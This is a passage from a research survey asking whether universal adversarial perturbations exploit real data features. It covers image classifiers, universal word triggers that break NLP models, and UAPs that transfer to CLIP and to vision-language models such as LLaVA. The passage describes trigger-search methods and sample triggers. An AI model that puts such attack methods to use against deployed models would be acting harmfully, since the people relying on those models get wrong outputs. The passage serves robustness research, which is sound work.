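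The way networks train also suggests that perturbations contain class features. Gradient descent changes the first layer of a fully connected network by adding multiples of the training images to its weights. An attack that follows gradients combines these weights, so the perturbation is partly made of training images. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* analyses networks with one hidden layer, trained on examples at right angles to one another. It concludes that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class features for a new network to generalise.

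In the earlier linear example with 10,000 weak features, UAPs would pass the relabelling test perfectly. The UAP for class +1 adds 0.06 to every feature, and the one for class −1 subtracts 0.06. Because the new labels t are random, the features' link to the true label averages out, and each feature is 0.06t on average. A new classifier trained on enough of these inputs gives every feature the same positive weight. This is the original classifier, so it gets 99.87% of ordinary inputs right. If UAPs for deep networks simply combined all the weak features that a network uses, they should do well on this test too.

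### The test with UAPs

Park and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten broader ones, such as dogs, birds and trucks. They used PGD for both kinds of perturbation and ResNet-18 for both the attacked and the new networks.

The researchers changed the procedure for UAPs. Computing a separate UAP for every image would have taken too much computation, so they used one per batch. A UAP also fails on some images, so they kept only the images that the attacked network assigned to the target class, and reduced the per-image dataset to match. They balanced the result so that an image's original class did not predict its new label. For each dataset, they tried several training settings and reported the best test accuracy.

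| Images and budget | Trained on UAPs | Trained on per-image perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ2, ε = 6 | 23.2% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet-M10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 26.5% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 1 | 23.3% | 64.3% |

Training on UAPs beat guessing by 13 to 17 percentage points, a fifth to a quarter of the improvement from per-image perturbations. The absolute scores are very low. Park and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 with fixed, randomly initialised features scores more than 30%.

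The transfer results support the same conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the real task best from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if learning and transfer both depend on shared features. Park and colleagues tested transfer from a ResNet-18 to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16. UAPs transferred less well than per-image perturbations for every target class, and models also learn less of the real task from them.

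### What happens as more images share a perturbation

A per-image perturbation is a UAP computed for a single image, so the researchers could move gradually from one kind to the other by computing each perturbation for a group of K images and varying K. They repeated the relabelling test for each value of K, using ImageNet-M10 and the ℓ2 budget of 6.

| Images sharing a perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
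|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy drops as soon as two images share a perturbation, stays about the same for up to eight images, and then falls steeply. The last accuracy in the series is below the 23.2% in the main experiment, possibly because the researchers used one training setting for this series instead of picking the best of several.

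Halving the perturbation budget did no harm, so having to share a budget doesn't explain the lower result for pairs of images. Per-image perturbations of size 3 gave 76.6%, slightly above the 74.5% for per-image perturbations of size 6. If sharing the budget were the cause, a perturbation of size 6 computed for two images should have done about as well as a per-image perturbation of size 3, but pairs gave only 57.1%. This control covers only pairs, so a much smaller effective budget could still matter when hundreds of images share a perturbation.

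Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation differs in kind from a per-image one because it has to interact with the different non-robust features of each image. For example, per-image perturbations towards "bird" might strengthen a faint texture in one photograph and a curve in another. A UAP can use only what works in nearly all images.

Computing each UAP from similar images made the UAPs only slightly more useful. Accuracy was 23.9% when the researchers used images of one class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when they used a single original ImageNet class, such as one breed of terrier.

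### Could the signal come from robust features?

The test is meant to measure non-robust features, since a small perturbation cannot turn a dog into a bird that people would recognise. But the perturbation can make the dog very slightly more bird-like, and a new network might learn from this faint change in a robust feature. Goh (2019) calls this leakage in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

A numerical example from Ilyas and colleagues' reply shows how leakage works. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1, so it is clearly robust. After random relabelling, its average product with the new label (+1 for "cat", −1 for "dog") is 0. The attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, which raises the average product to 0.1. A network could use this weak correlation to tell real cats from real dogs. Under the fixed rule, leakage cannot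 help. A dog relabelled as a cat still has a value of −0.9 after the attack, so a network that relied on this feature would learn to label real dogs as cats.

Goh estimated the leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a linear model on only the ten features of a provably robust linear classifier. The model scored 23.5% with Ilyas and colleagues' randomly relabelled images and 6.81%, worse than guessing, with the images relabelled by a fixed rule. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but this appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The total on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share than Goh's comparison implies. The estimate is also only a lower bound, because a non-linear model might extract more from robust features. Goh concludes that the random version's results should be interpreted with caution but that the fixed-rule version's are more reliable.

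Leakage is a more serious concern for UAPs because their total score is not much higher than Goh's 23.5%. Park and colleagues therefore ran two controls on ImageNet-M10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, for which the main result was 26.5%. In the first, they moved every label to the next class. The new network scored up to 19.1%, clearly above the 10% expected by chance, even though the robust features pointed to the wrong label. Some of the signal must therefore come from non-robust features.

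In the second control, they kept the internal features of already trained networks fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the relabelled UAP images.

| Source of the fixed features | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| The attacked network | 36.9% |
| Same architecture, different random start | 35.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.3% |
| None (new network trained from scratch) | 26.5% |

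Robust features alone gave 22.3%, less than the 26.5% from scratch and much less than the 35.0% from a separately trained ordinary network. Park and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs but cannot account for the whole signal. Still, 22.3% is 12 points above guessing and 26.5% is less than 17 points above it, so the second control alone does not rule out a large contribution from robust features. The first control is better evidence that non-robust features matter.

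A third experiment tested whether UAPs work through robust features. If they do, amplifying a UAP should affect an adversarially trained network, which relies on such features. Park and colleagues multiplied a UAP for "bird" by increasing factors, and two ordinary networks labelled more and more images as birds, although only one of them had been used to compute the UAP. The adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. It did respond to a universal pattern computed for it with a budget of 30 instead of 6. That pattern also fooled the ordinary network, even when scaled down.

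This can be consistent with the 22.3% from robust features, although the two seem to conflict, because a linear classifier can learn from changes in these features that are too slight or too inconsistent to alter the robust network's own predictions. The scaling test suggests that UAPs fool ordinary networks mainly through non-robust features, but robust features may still contribute to what a new network learns from UAPs.

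### UAPs are more recognisable but teach less

Park and colleagues tested whether the recognisable parts of UAPs are also the effective ones. They cut 64 random 80 × 80-pixel patches from each UAP and measured how often each patch alone changed an image's predicted class to the target. The most effective patches looked most like the target, such as the faint outline of a bird's head. For ℓ2 perturbations, they first scaled all the patches to the same magnitude, so that none would be more effective just because it was stronger.

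The less recognisable areas also contribute to a perturbation's success. In ℓ∞ UAPs, blanking out the weakest patches lowered the success rate, and so did replacing them with copies of the strongest.

UAPs also keep working when an attacker shifts them horizontally or vertically relative to the image. After shifts of more than eight pixels, the success rate of per-image perturbations fell to chance level (10%), while UAPs still caused the model to assign a noticeable share of images to the target class.

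Park and colleagues count this as another similarity to human vision, but by their own explanation it largely follows from universality. A photograph shifted a few pixels to the left is still a typical photograph, so a UAP should work on it. If the network's answer doesn't change when the photograph and the UAP shift together, then adding the UAP to the shifted photograph has the same effect as shifting the UAP to the right and adding it to the original. The shifted UAP should therefore work too, even if it doesn't resemble anything.

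The recognisable shapes became obvious only when about 64 or more images shared a perturbation, but accuracy in the relabelling test had already halved with 16 images. The useful signal therefore fades before the shapes emerge, so the shapes are unlikely to simply displace it.

A pattern can look like a bird to a person without affecting an adversarially trained network. Park and colleagues infer that some non-robust features are intelligible to people but very faint. An ordinary network may respond to a trace of a bird's head that a person sees only after magnifying the pattern.

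### Little signal, or an easy shortcut?

The test measures what a new network learns from UAPs, which could be much less than what they contain. The low scores therefore don't establish that UAPs contain few features that help classify real photographs, though that is the simplest explanation.

Suppose the linear example has one extra input value that is always 0 in ordinary data, and each UAP also shifts this value by 0.06 towards its target class. Since the value has no noise, it reveals the label of every relabelled training example, and a new classifier could rely on it alone. That classifier would do no better than chance on ordinary inputs, where the value is 0, so it would fail the test even though the UAP also contains all 10,000 legitimate features.

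Networks readily take shortcuts of this kind. Some researchers make images "unlearnable" by adding faint patterns that stop networks trained on them from working on ordinary images. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) reports that linear models easily fit these patterns, and that artificial patterns designed to be equally easy to fit also disrupt deep networks. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) added matching and non-matching patterns to test images and found that, when every class has its own pattern, the pattern determines what the trained network predicts. Shortcuts can also be created without attacking a network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that blur images or alter a few pixels.

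Shortcuts can also damage a network's internal features. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) retrained the final layer of networks that had learned from such class patterns. Some still did worse than a ResNet-18 with random features, which reached 40%. Park and colleagues' UAP-trained networks also scored below a network with random features. Unlearnable images, however, keep their correct labels, so the network neglects real features in favour of the pattern, while the labels in the relabelling test have no connection to the original photographs.

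Park and colleagues used one UAP for a whole batch, so the new network trained on fewer distinct perturbations than in the per-image test. To address this, they increased the number of different UAPs, but accuracy rose only marginally. Varying the patterns in other ways also had little effect.

This control is weaker than it sounds, because different UAPs for the same target tend to look alike. A hundred UAPs with the same faint bird's head may offer the same shortcut as one. Even when the researchers penalised similarity inside the network, the same motifs reappeared in different positions. They think the low inner products that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found between UAPs overstate their variety, since two patterns can differ pixel by pixel and still have similar content. Patterns for separate species of bird were more varied, but computing them required a network trained on the finer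 labels.

The results for small groups of images suggest that repetition is only part of the explanation. When pairs of images shared a perturbation, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 57.1%, even though each perturbation was still specific to two images, so something about the perturbations themselves must have changed.

However, the experiment with fixed features suggests that training from scratch misses part of the signal. A linear classifier using the features of a separately trained ordinary network reached 35.0%, compared with 26.5% for a network that had to learn its own features from the same images. The fixed features came from training on correctly labelled photographs, which helps the classifier, but it still had to learn from the UAPs which features go with which class. A network trained from scratch on per-image perturbations reached 78.7%, so the missed signal probably accounts for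 only part of the gap between the two kinds of perturbation.

The low scores may also mean that UAPs contain legitimate features, but too few of them. A UAP needs only one effective feature of its target class, whereas a classifier needs enough features to recognise birds from behind, in flight or partly hidden by leaves. If every UAP for "bird" contains much the same head, a new network could learn a legitimate feature and still misclassify most photographs. The relabelling score is therefore better evidence of the range of useful features in UAPs than of whether those features are legitimate.

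### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others, show how the test turns out when there are no useful features to learn. Each step of the attack added the gradient for fooling the first network to the average gradient for keeping the others correct, so anything the networks had in common tended to cancel.

Nakkiran then used the fixed-rule version of the test and measured how often the new network predicted either the true class or the next class on the list, which is the label that images with the same visible content had in training.

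| Perturbations | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned almost entirely from the visible content, so it mislabeled most test images. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this, finding test accuracy of 7.8% under the fixed rule and 11.3% with random labels. Engstrom and colleagues point out in their response that networks also learned nothing from perturbations designed not to transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

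By this standard, UAPs are not pure bugs, though they may be partly bugs. A model trained on them under the fixed rule reached 19.1% accuracy on the true classes, and they transfer to some extent. The 19.1% is hard to interpret further because results under the fixed rule depend heavily on the attack. For ordinary per-image perturbations on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran reported 23.7%, while Ilyas and colleagues reported 43.7% with a smaller perturbation budget.

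Crawford and colleagues found another way to tell the two kinds apart. They flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, using the same changes as in training. Images made with ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to their original label. Training teaches a network to recognise real features despite such changes, but it doesn't make bugs resistant to them. This result doesn't conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that shifts defeat per-image perturbations, because they shifted only the perturbation, whereas this test transforms the image and the perturbation together. UAPs' tolerance of shifts suggests that they don't depend on such fragile bugs, although none of these studies applied Crawford and colleagues' measure to UAPs.

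### Are non-robust features real features?

Even a high score in the relabelling test would not satisfy every critic. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under different methods of learning, not just when a network trains on labels. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels:

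- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images.

Li and colleagues used another method from Ilyas and colleagues, rather than UAPs or the relabelling procedure described above. It adjusts one image until an ordinary network's internal features for it match those of a second image, then gives it the second image's label. Doing the same with an adversarially trained network produces a dataset of robust features. Li and colleagues trained a network on each dataset, fitted a linear classifier to the features it had learned, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

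On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features under the least favourable method and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.134 and 0.672. With supervised training alone, Ilyas and colleagues' results gave almost equal ratios on CIFAR-10, 0.823 and 0.854. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that a network has learned to associate with a class.

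The backdoor comparison leaves out an important difference. A backdoor works only when someone adds the pattern to an image, whereas the non-robust features in the relabelling test helped to classify unmodified images. The ratios may also be low because a network that learns without labels is rewarded for representing whatever makes up most of the image. In this dataset, that is the visible content of the first image, which is unrelated to the label, so the network may never learn the faint pattern that is related to it. In that case, the features would be hard to find without labels but could still predict the class.

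Non-robust features still count as legitimate under the hypothesis about UAPs because they help to label held-out images. Li and colleagues in effect propose a stricter definition of legitimacy. Their results still limit the hypothesis's scope, because per-image adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. The features an attack can exploit therefore depend on the training objective as well as the data.

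Later studies also question whether robust features are robust. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on a dataset of robust features produced a fairly robust network, but Li and colleagues found little robustness under stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues found that, with ε = 8/255, a network trained on such a dataset had 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

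When Crawford and colleagues examined the successful attacks at this budget, fewer than 10% looked like bugs, even though the dataset was supposed to contain only robust features. The others changed features that separately trained copies of the network also used. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had recovered non-robust features from the supposedly robust images, because the robust features were themselves partly made up of non-robust ones. The features a network uses depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset.

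*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the philosophical side of the dispute, which is whether features that predict well but that people cannot see are real aspects of the world or artefacts. One practical approach is to check whether these features still work when conditions change. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images altered by blur, noise, compression and changes in contrast. The accuracy of networks trained only on non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on most datasets, with PneumoniaMNIST as the exception. On PathMNIST, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% on unaltered images to 24.89% on altered ones, while an adversarially trained network's fell only from 76.08% to 45.78%. Non-robust features therefore improved predictions on images like those in the training set, but relying on them became a disadvantage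 when the images changed.

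## What are the exploited features: textures, frequencies or dataset artefacts?

UAPs for image classifiers exploit fine detail and texture, and networks use both to label new photographs correctly. But simple wave patterns and computer-generated noise, which belong to no class, can also fool networks. The link between the exploited feature and the correct label is clearest in text classification, where researchers have traced universal attacks to individual words that help models score well on test data but have little to do with the task.

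### Single waves as universal perturbations

A Fourier wave is a regular pattern of stripes across the whole image. Tsuzuku and Sato report in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that a single wave can fool a convolutional network on a large share of images. They arrived at Fourier waves by applying the linear account to convolution.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If the input is a single wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency, though its strength and position may change. In a stack of such layers without activation functions, each frequency therefore passes through separately, and the weights determine how much the stack amplifies it. The input pattern with the largest effect is then a single wave in some combination of colours. Tsuzuku and Sato proved this for layers that treat opposite edges of the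 image as joined, and extended the proof to networks with batch normalisation or skip connections. Layers that shrink the image mix certain frequencies, so the most effective pattern becomes a sum of a few waves.

Real networks do have activation functions, so the researchers tested the prediction by adding one wave at a time to a batch of images and counting the changed labels. An attacker needs only the predicted labels and chooses only two numbers, the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies. For ImageNet, the researchers used the same wave against four networks. The table compares its fooling rates with those of random noise and of the original UAPs, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for networks with different weights.

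| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, ε = 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave, ε = 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Single wave, ε = 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Best original UAP, ε = 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing a separate wave for each network gave fooling rates at ε = 10 from 50.7% for DenseNet to 82.3% for WideResNet, compared with 5–8% for random noise. Hundreds of different waves worked on the CIFAR datasets. Changing a single pixel as much as possible fooled the networks on almost no images. On MNIST, however, the best wave changed fewer than 1% of labels for three of the four networks, even at ε = 30.

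The sensitivity seems to come at least partly from convolution. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained a fully connected network on the same datasets, in most cases it was not especially sensitive to any frequency. This complicates the hypothesis that UAPs exploit legitimate features. If convolution itself makes networks vulnerable to waves, the same wave could fool several convolutional networks even if they shared no learned features.

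However, the architecture explains only why the sensitive directions are waves. The learned weights determine which frequencies a network amplifies, and the sensitive frequencies varied between datasets. A network might amplify a frequency because that frequency helps separate the classes. Tsuzuku and Sato did not test whether the strength of these waves in ordinary photographs predicts the label, so their experiments don't show whether the waves exploit legitimate features.

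### Fine detail and hidden images

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) attributes UAPs to networks' sensitivity to high frequencies, or fine detail. It compares UAPs with a method for hiding pictures, in which one network turns a secret picture into a faint pattern that can be added to any photograph, and a second network recovers the secret from the result. In both cases, a network's output depends mainly on the faint pattern, even though the photograph is much stronger.

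Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so they interfere less with a high-frequency pattern. To test this explanation, the researchers made the first network divide the secret picture by ten, which left its frequencies unchanged. The second network could then recover the secret from the faint pattern alone, but not when the pattern was added to a photograph. Ordinary hiding also failed when they replaced the photograph with random noise, which is full of high frequencies. The average pixel error in the recovered picture rose from 3.5 to 98.3.

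They also tested which frequencies a classifier relies on by combining the low frequencies of one ImageNet photograph with the high frequencies of another. To a person, the hybrid looks more like the photograph that supplied the low frequencies. With a cutoff of about ten waves across the image, VGG19 assigned hybrids the class of the high-frequency photograph 20.39% of the time and that of the low-frequency photograph 0.52% of the time. Accuracy was 31.07% on the high-frequency part of a photograph alone and 10.62% on the low-frequency part alone.

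With 1,000 classes, 31% accuracy is far above chance, so high frequencies contain legitimate features here, as they do in CIFAR-10. But a UAP can use the same frequencies without containing the same features. Random noise also has a lot of high-frequency content, yet it changes few labels.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that UAPs that fool a network on most images are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. Forcing a UAP to be smooth made it much less effective, while removing its low frequencies, up to about 30 waves across the image, only reduced the fooling rate on VGG19 from 94.4% to 90.1%. Tsuzuku and Sato found nearly the opposite. In their tests, ImageNet networks were relatively robust to high frequencies and most sensitive to low and middle ones, and the original UAPs were also concentrated in those low and middle frequencies.

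Part of this disagreement comes from how each study divides low from high frequencies. An image 224 pixels wide can contain up to 112 waves across. A cutoff of ten therefore classes about 99% of all frequency components as high, including many that Tsuzuku and Sato would call middle. Even the UAP without low frequencies kept more than 90% of the components. The two sets of results are compatible if UAPs mainly use frequencies above those that dominate photographs but well below the highest an image can contain.

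The competition between a UAP and the photograph may also explain why some images consistently resist UAPs. When Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG19 with a UAP targeting "red panda", the attack succeeded on about 40% of images from the most resistant classes and 100% of images from the least resistant. The resistant classes had fine, repeated patterns, such as a peacock's feathers, while the vulnerable ones had smooth surfaces, such as a white washbasin.

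### Texture and shape

Feathers, fur and scales are textures, and earlier studies found that textures alone are enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. Textures are therefore legitimate features on that dataset, even though a person would normally rely more on an animal's shape. A network that relies on texture may also respond to textures that match none of its classes.

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz González and colleagues (2018) used two types of noise from computer graphics as universal attacks. Perlin noise looks like clouds or marble, and Gabor noise looks like patches of stripes. An attacker needs only good settings for a few parameters that control the pattern, not the network's weights or training images. They tested the noise at ε = 16 on networks including Inception v3 and VGG-19, and measured how its success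 depended on the parameter settings. Like the checkerboard that Zhang and colleagues used, the noise comes from a formula rather than photographs of any class, so it may work by disrupting texture in general.

If reliance on texture were the main cause of the vulnerability, a network that relied on shape should resist UAPs better. Co and colleagues tested this in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) with ResNet-50 networks, some of them trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which keeps the overall shapes in ImageNet photographs but replaces their textures with unrelated ones. They computed a UAP with ε = 10 for each network.

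| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under UAP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 7.50% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 7.65% |
| Both | 74.59% | 8.33% |

Shape bias barely improved robustness to UAPs. Training only on Stylized-ImageNet lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points and raised accuracy under UAP by 0.15 points. These figures may slightly overstate the attacks' strength for all three networks, because the researchers computed the UAPs on the same 50,000 validation images they used for testing.

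Co and colleagues conclude that training on stylised images changes which features a UAP can exploit but does not make the network less vulnerable. The network trained only on stylised images was the most resistant to UAPs computed for other networks, yet a UAP computed for it still fooled it on more than 90% of images. They also took a network trained on both stylised images and ImageNet and trained it further on ImageNet alone. UAPs then affected it almost exactly as they affected the network trained only on ImageNet, and the UAPs computed for the two networks looked very similar. All the networks had the same architecture, so the training images must have influenced which patterns worked.

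This supports the idea that UAPs exploit something networks learn from data, but it doesn't mean that UAPs for the shape-biased network contain shapes. A network still has to detect edges to recognise shapes, and a faint pattern could interfere with that detection. Stylised images also differ from ordinary photographs in more than texture.

Co and colleagues also averaged the output probabilities of the three networks in the table, because UAPs for the differently trained networks did not transfer perfectly. The combined model had a clean accuracy of 76.02%, which fell to 20.37% under the most damaging UAP they had generated. However, they had computed those UAPs for single networks, and a UAP designed for the combined model would probably do more damage.

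### Words that give the answer away

In text, researchers can often name the exploited feature. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of words that cause errors when added to almost any input. These triggers are the textual counterpart of UAPs, but the attacker limits their length instead of their norm, and a reader can easily see them.

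One of the tasks was natural-language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The researchers used SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and added a single word to the front of every hypothesis. To choose the word, they started with "the" and calculated how changing its vector would change the loss for the wrong label they wanted the model to predict. They used this gradient to estimate which word in the vocabulary would lower the loss most, swapped it in, and repeated the process on new batches of examples.

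The search used two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. The third model, kept for testing, was a version of Decomposable Attention that represents words with ELMo, which takes their context into account.

| Correct label | Word added | ESIM accuracy | Decomposable Attention accuracy | ELMo version accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | No word | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
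| Entailment | "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | No word | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | No word | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

Decomposable Attention labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front. The word can change what a sentence means, so some of these answers may be correct. That explanation is less plausible for "championship", which made the same model label 98.40% of the entailment examples as neutral.

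Wallace and colleagues traced these errors to associations between words and labels in SNLI. They ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is high if the word and the label occur together more often than by chance. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction. "Sleeping" and "cats" were above the 99.9th percentile for the same label, probably because people asked to write a false statement about a scene often wrote that someone was asleep or that there were cats in it.

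The researchers then chose words from these statistics instead of searching for an attack. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. Image studies lack a test this direct, in which a feature found in the data without using a model works as a universal attack.

These words are legitimate features by the definition used for this hypothesis, since they help to predict labels on held-out data. They work there because the test set comes from the same writers and instructions as the training set. But they aren't reliable evidence of whether a hypothesis follows from its premise. If the premise is "The street is empty", the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street" follows from it, even though "nobody" is associated with contradiction in SNLI. A model that ignored this association might lose clean accuracy on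 SNLI's test set and still be better at inference.

Triggers rarely changed other labels to entailment. For example, "joyously" had little effect on contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A fixed trigger cannot exploit this habit, because it would need to repeat different words for each premise. A model can therefore rely on a misleading shortcut that a universal attack cannot exploit.

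Word associations do not explain every trigger. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, Wallace and colleagues added text meant to make a model called BiDAF answer every "where" question with "new york". The best trigger succeeded 46.7% of the time. Surrounding "new york" with words that often appear next to the answers to such questions succeeded 19.9% of the time, little better than adding "new york" alone (16.9%). Adding the meaningless phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews reduced a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

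### Patterns that transfer between many models

If networks learn the exploited features from data, models trained in very different ways should still share some vulnerabilities. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, are one test of this. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compares seven of them with a conventionally trained ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet photographs. Researchers add labels only at the end, to fit a linear classifier to each self-supervised model's features.

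UAPs halved the conventional network's accuracy. Among the seven self-supervised models, the relative reduction ranged from 36–38% for MoCoV3 to 50% for SwAV, so a model can be vulnerable to UAPs without being trained on labels. But the training method matters a great deal, because MoCoV1, an early version of MoCoV3 that also learned from ImageNet, lost 77% of its accuracy.

These figures are averages over many attacks, so they understate what the strongest UAP could do. Most of the attacks that Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy describe in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* are designed to distort a network's internal features rather than imitate a class.

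In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on a larger scale. They studied CLIP encoders, which are trained to match images with captions from the web and can classify a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class. They computed a single UAP with ε = 12 from up to 64 encoders, concentrating at each step on those it had fooled least, and then tested it on nine others. The table shows the share of their clean accuracy that these nine lost.

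| Models used to compute the UAP | Average loss, eight datasets | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A group of ordinary image classifiers | 50.8% | 30.9% |
| 1 CLIP encoder | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| 16 CLIP encoders | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| 64 CLIP encoders | 75.6% | 63.4% |

A UAP made for ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels instead of captions, did about as much damage as one made for a single CLIP encoder. The UAP made from 64 encoders also transferred to models that describe images in words, reducing a standard measure of caption quality on COCO photographs by 64.1% for BLIP2 and 29.6% for LLaVA-7B. This transfer is less surprising, because such models usually contain an image encoder similar to CLIP's. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to text by combining an image UAP with a fixed replacement word.

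There is some evidence that these patterns reflect the encoders' training data. Many of the patterns resemble buildings with fragments of text. But when Huang and colleagues used four encoders further trained on satellite and aerial images, the UAPs looked like aerial photographs, whether they were computed on aerial images or on ImageNet. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison relies on visual judgement and includes only four such encoders.

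People and models also seem to recognise different things in these UAPs, so a visible resemblance is a poor guide to the feature a UAP exploits. When Huang and colleagues added a building-like pattern to photographs of places, one CLIP encoder's most common prediction was "cheese factory", at 30.7%. For food photographs it was "cheese plate", and for the small CIFAR-100 images it was "ray", at 99.2%.

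Transfer can also come from a shared architecture, as the results for waves suggest. In the CLIP experiments, UAPs computed for convolutional encoders worked poorly on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, while UAPs computed for transformers worked on both types. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) also found uneven transfer between detectors of AI-generated images. Attacks transferred between detectors built on CLIP and on Swin, another transformer, about 56% of the time. Detectors built on DINOv2, a self-supervised model, resisted attacks computed for either of these, although attacks computed for DINOv2 succeeded about 30% of the time on the other two.

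Even if shared data causes the transfer, the exploited features may have little to do with the class the model predicts. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies how features interfere in small networks with more classes than dimensions, where evidence for one class also affects the scores of others.

For example, suppose a network arranges five classes evenly around a circle, with A, B and C in consecutive positions. One unit of evidence for B increases B's lead over A by 1 − cos 72° = 0.69, while one unit for C increases it by cos 72° − cos 144° = 1.12. An attacker who wants B to overtake A should therefore add some evidence for C as well, even though C is neither the original class nor the target.

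In these networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the best ones calculated from this interference, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Networks trained on similar data arranged their classes similarly, and the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains the relabelling test the same way, arguing that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

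Stevinson and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each input, so they did not show that this kind of interference produces UAPs. If it does, a UAP could work by activating legitimate features in combinations that never occur in real images. It could still transfer between networks because they have learned the same features from the same data.

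## How much accuracy do models lose when trained to resist universal perturbations?

Image classifiers trained to resist UAPs usually lose some clean accuracy, but much less than classifiers trained to resist per-image perturbations. The loss is about one to two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and, in most experiments, roughly three to seven points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Some classifiers have become slightly more resistant with no measurable loss of accuracy. All of these results depend on how strongly the researchers attacked the trained classifiers. Classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against UAPs lose far more accuracy.

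### Three kinds of risk

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen compare three ways of averaging a classifier's loss over the data. The maximum in each case covers every perturbation δ within the budget, including δ = 0.

- Expected risk is the average loss on clean images: E[ L(x, y) ].
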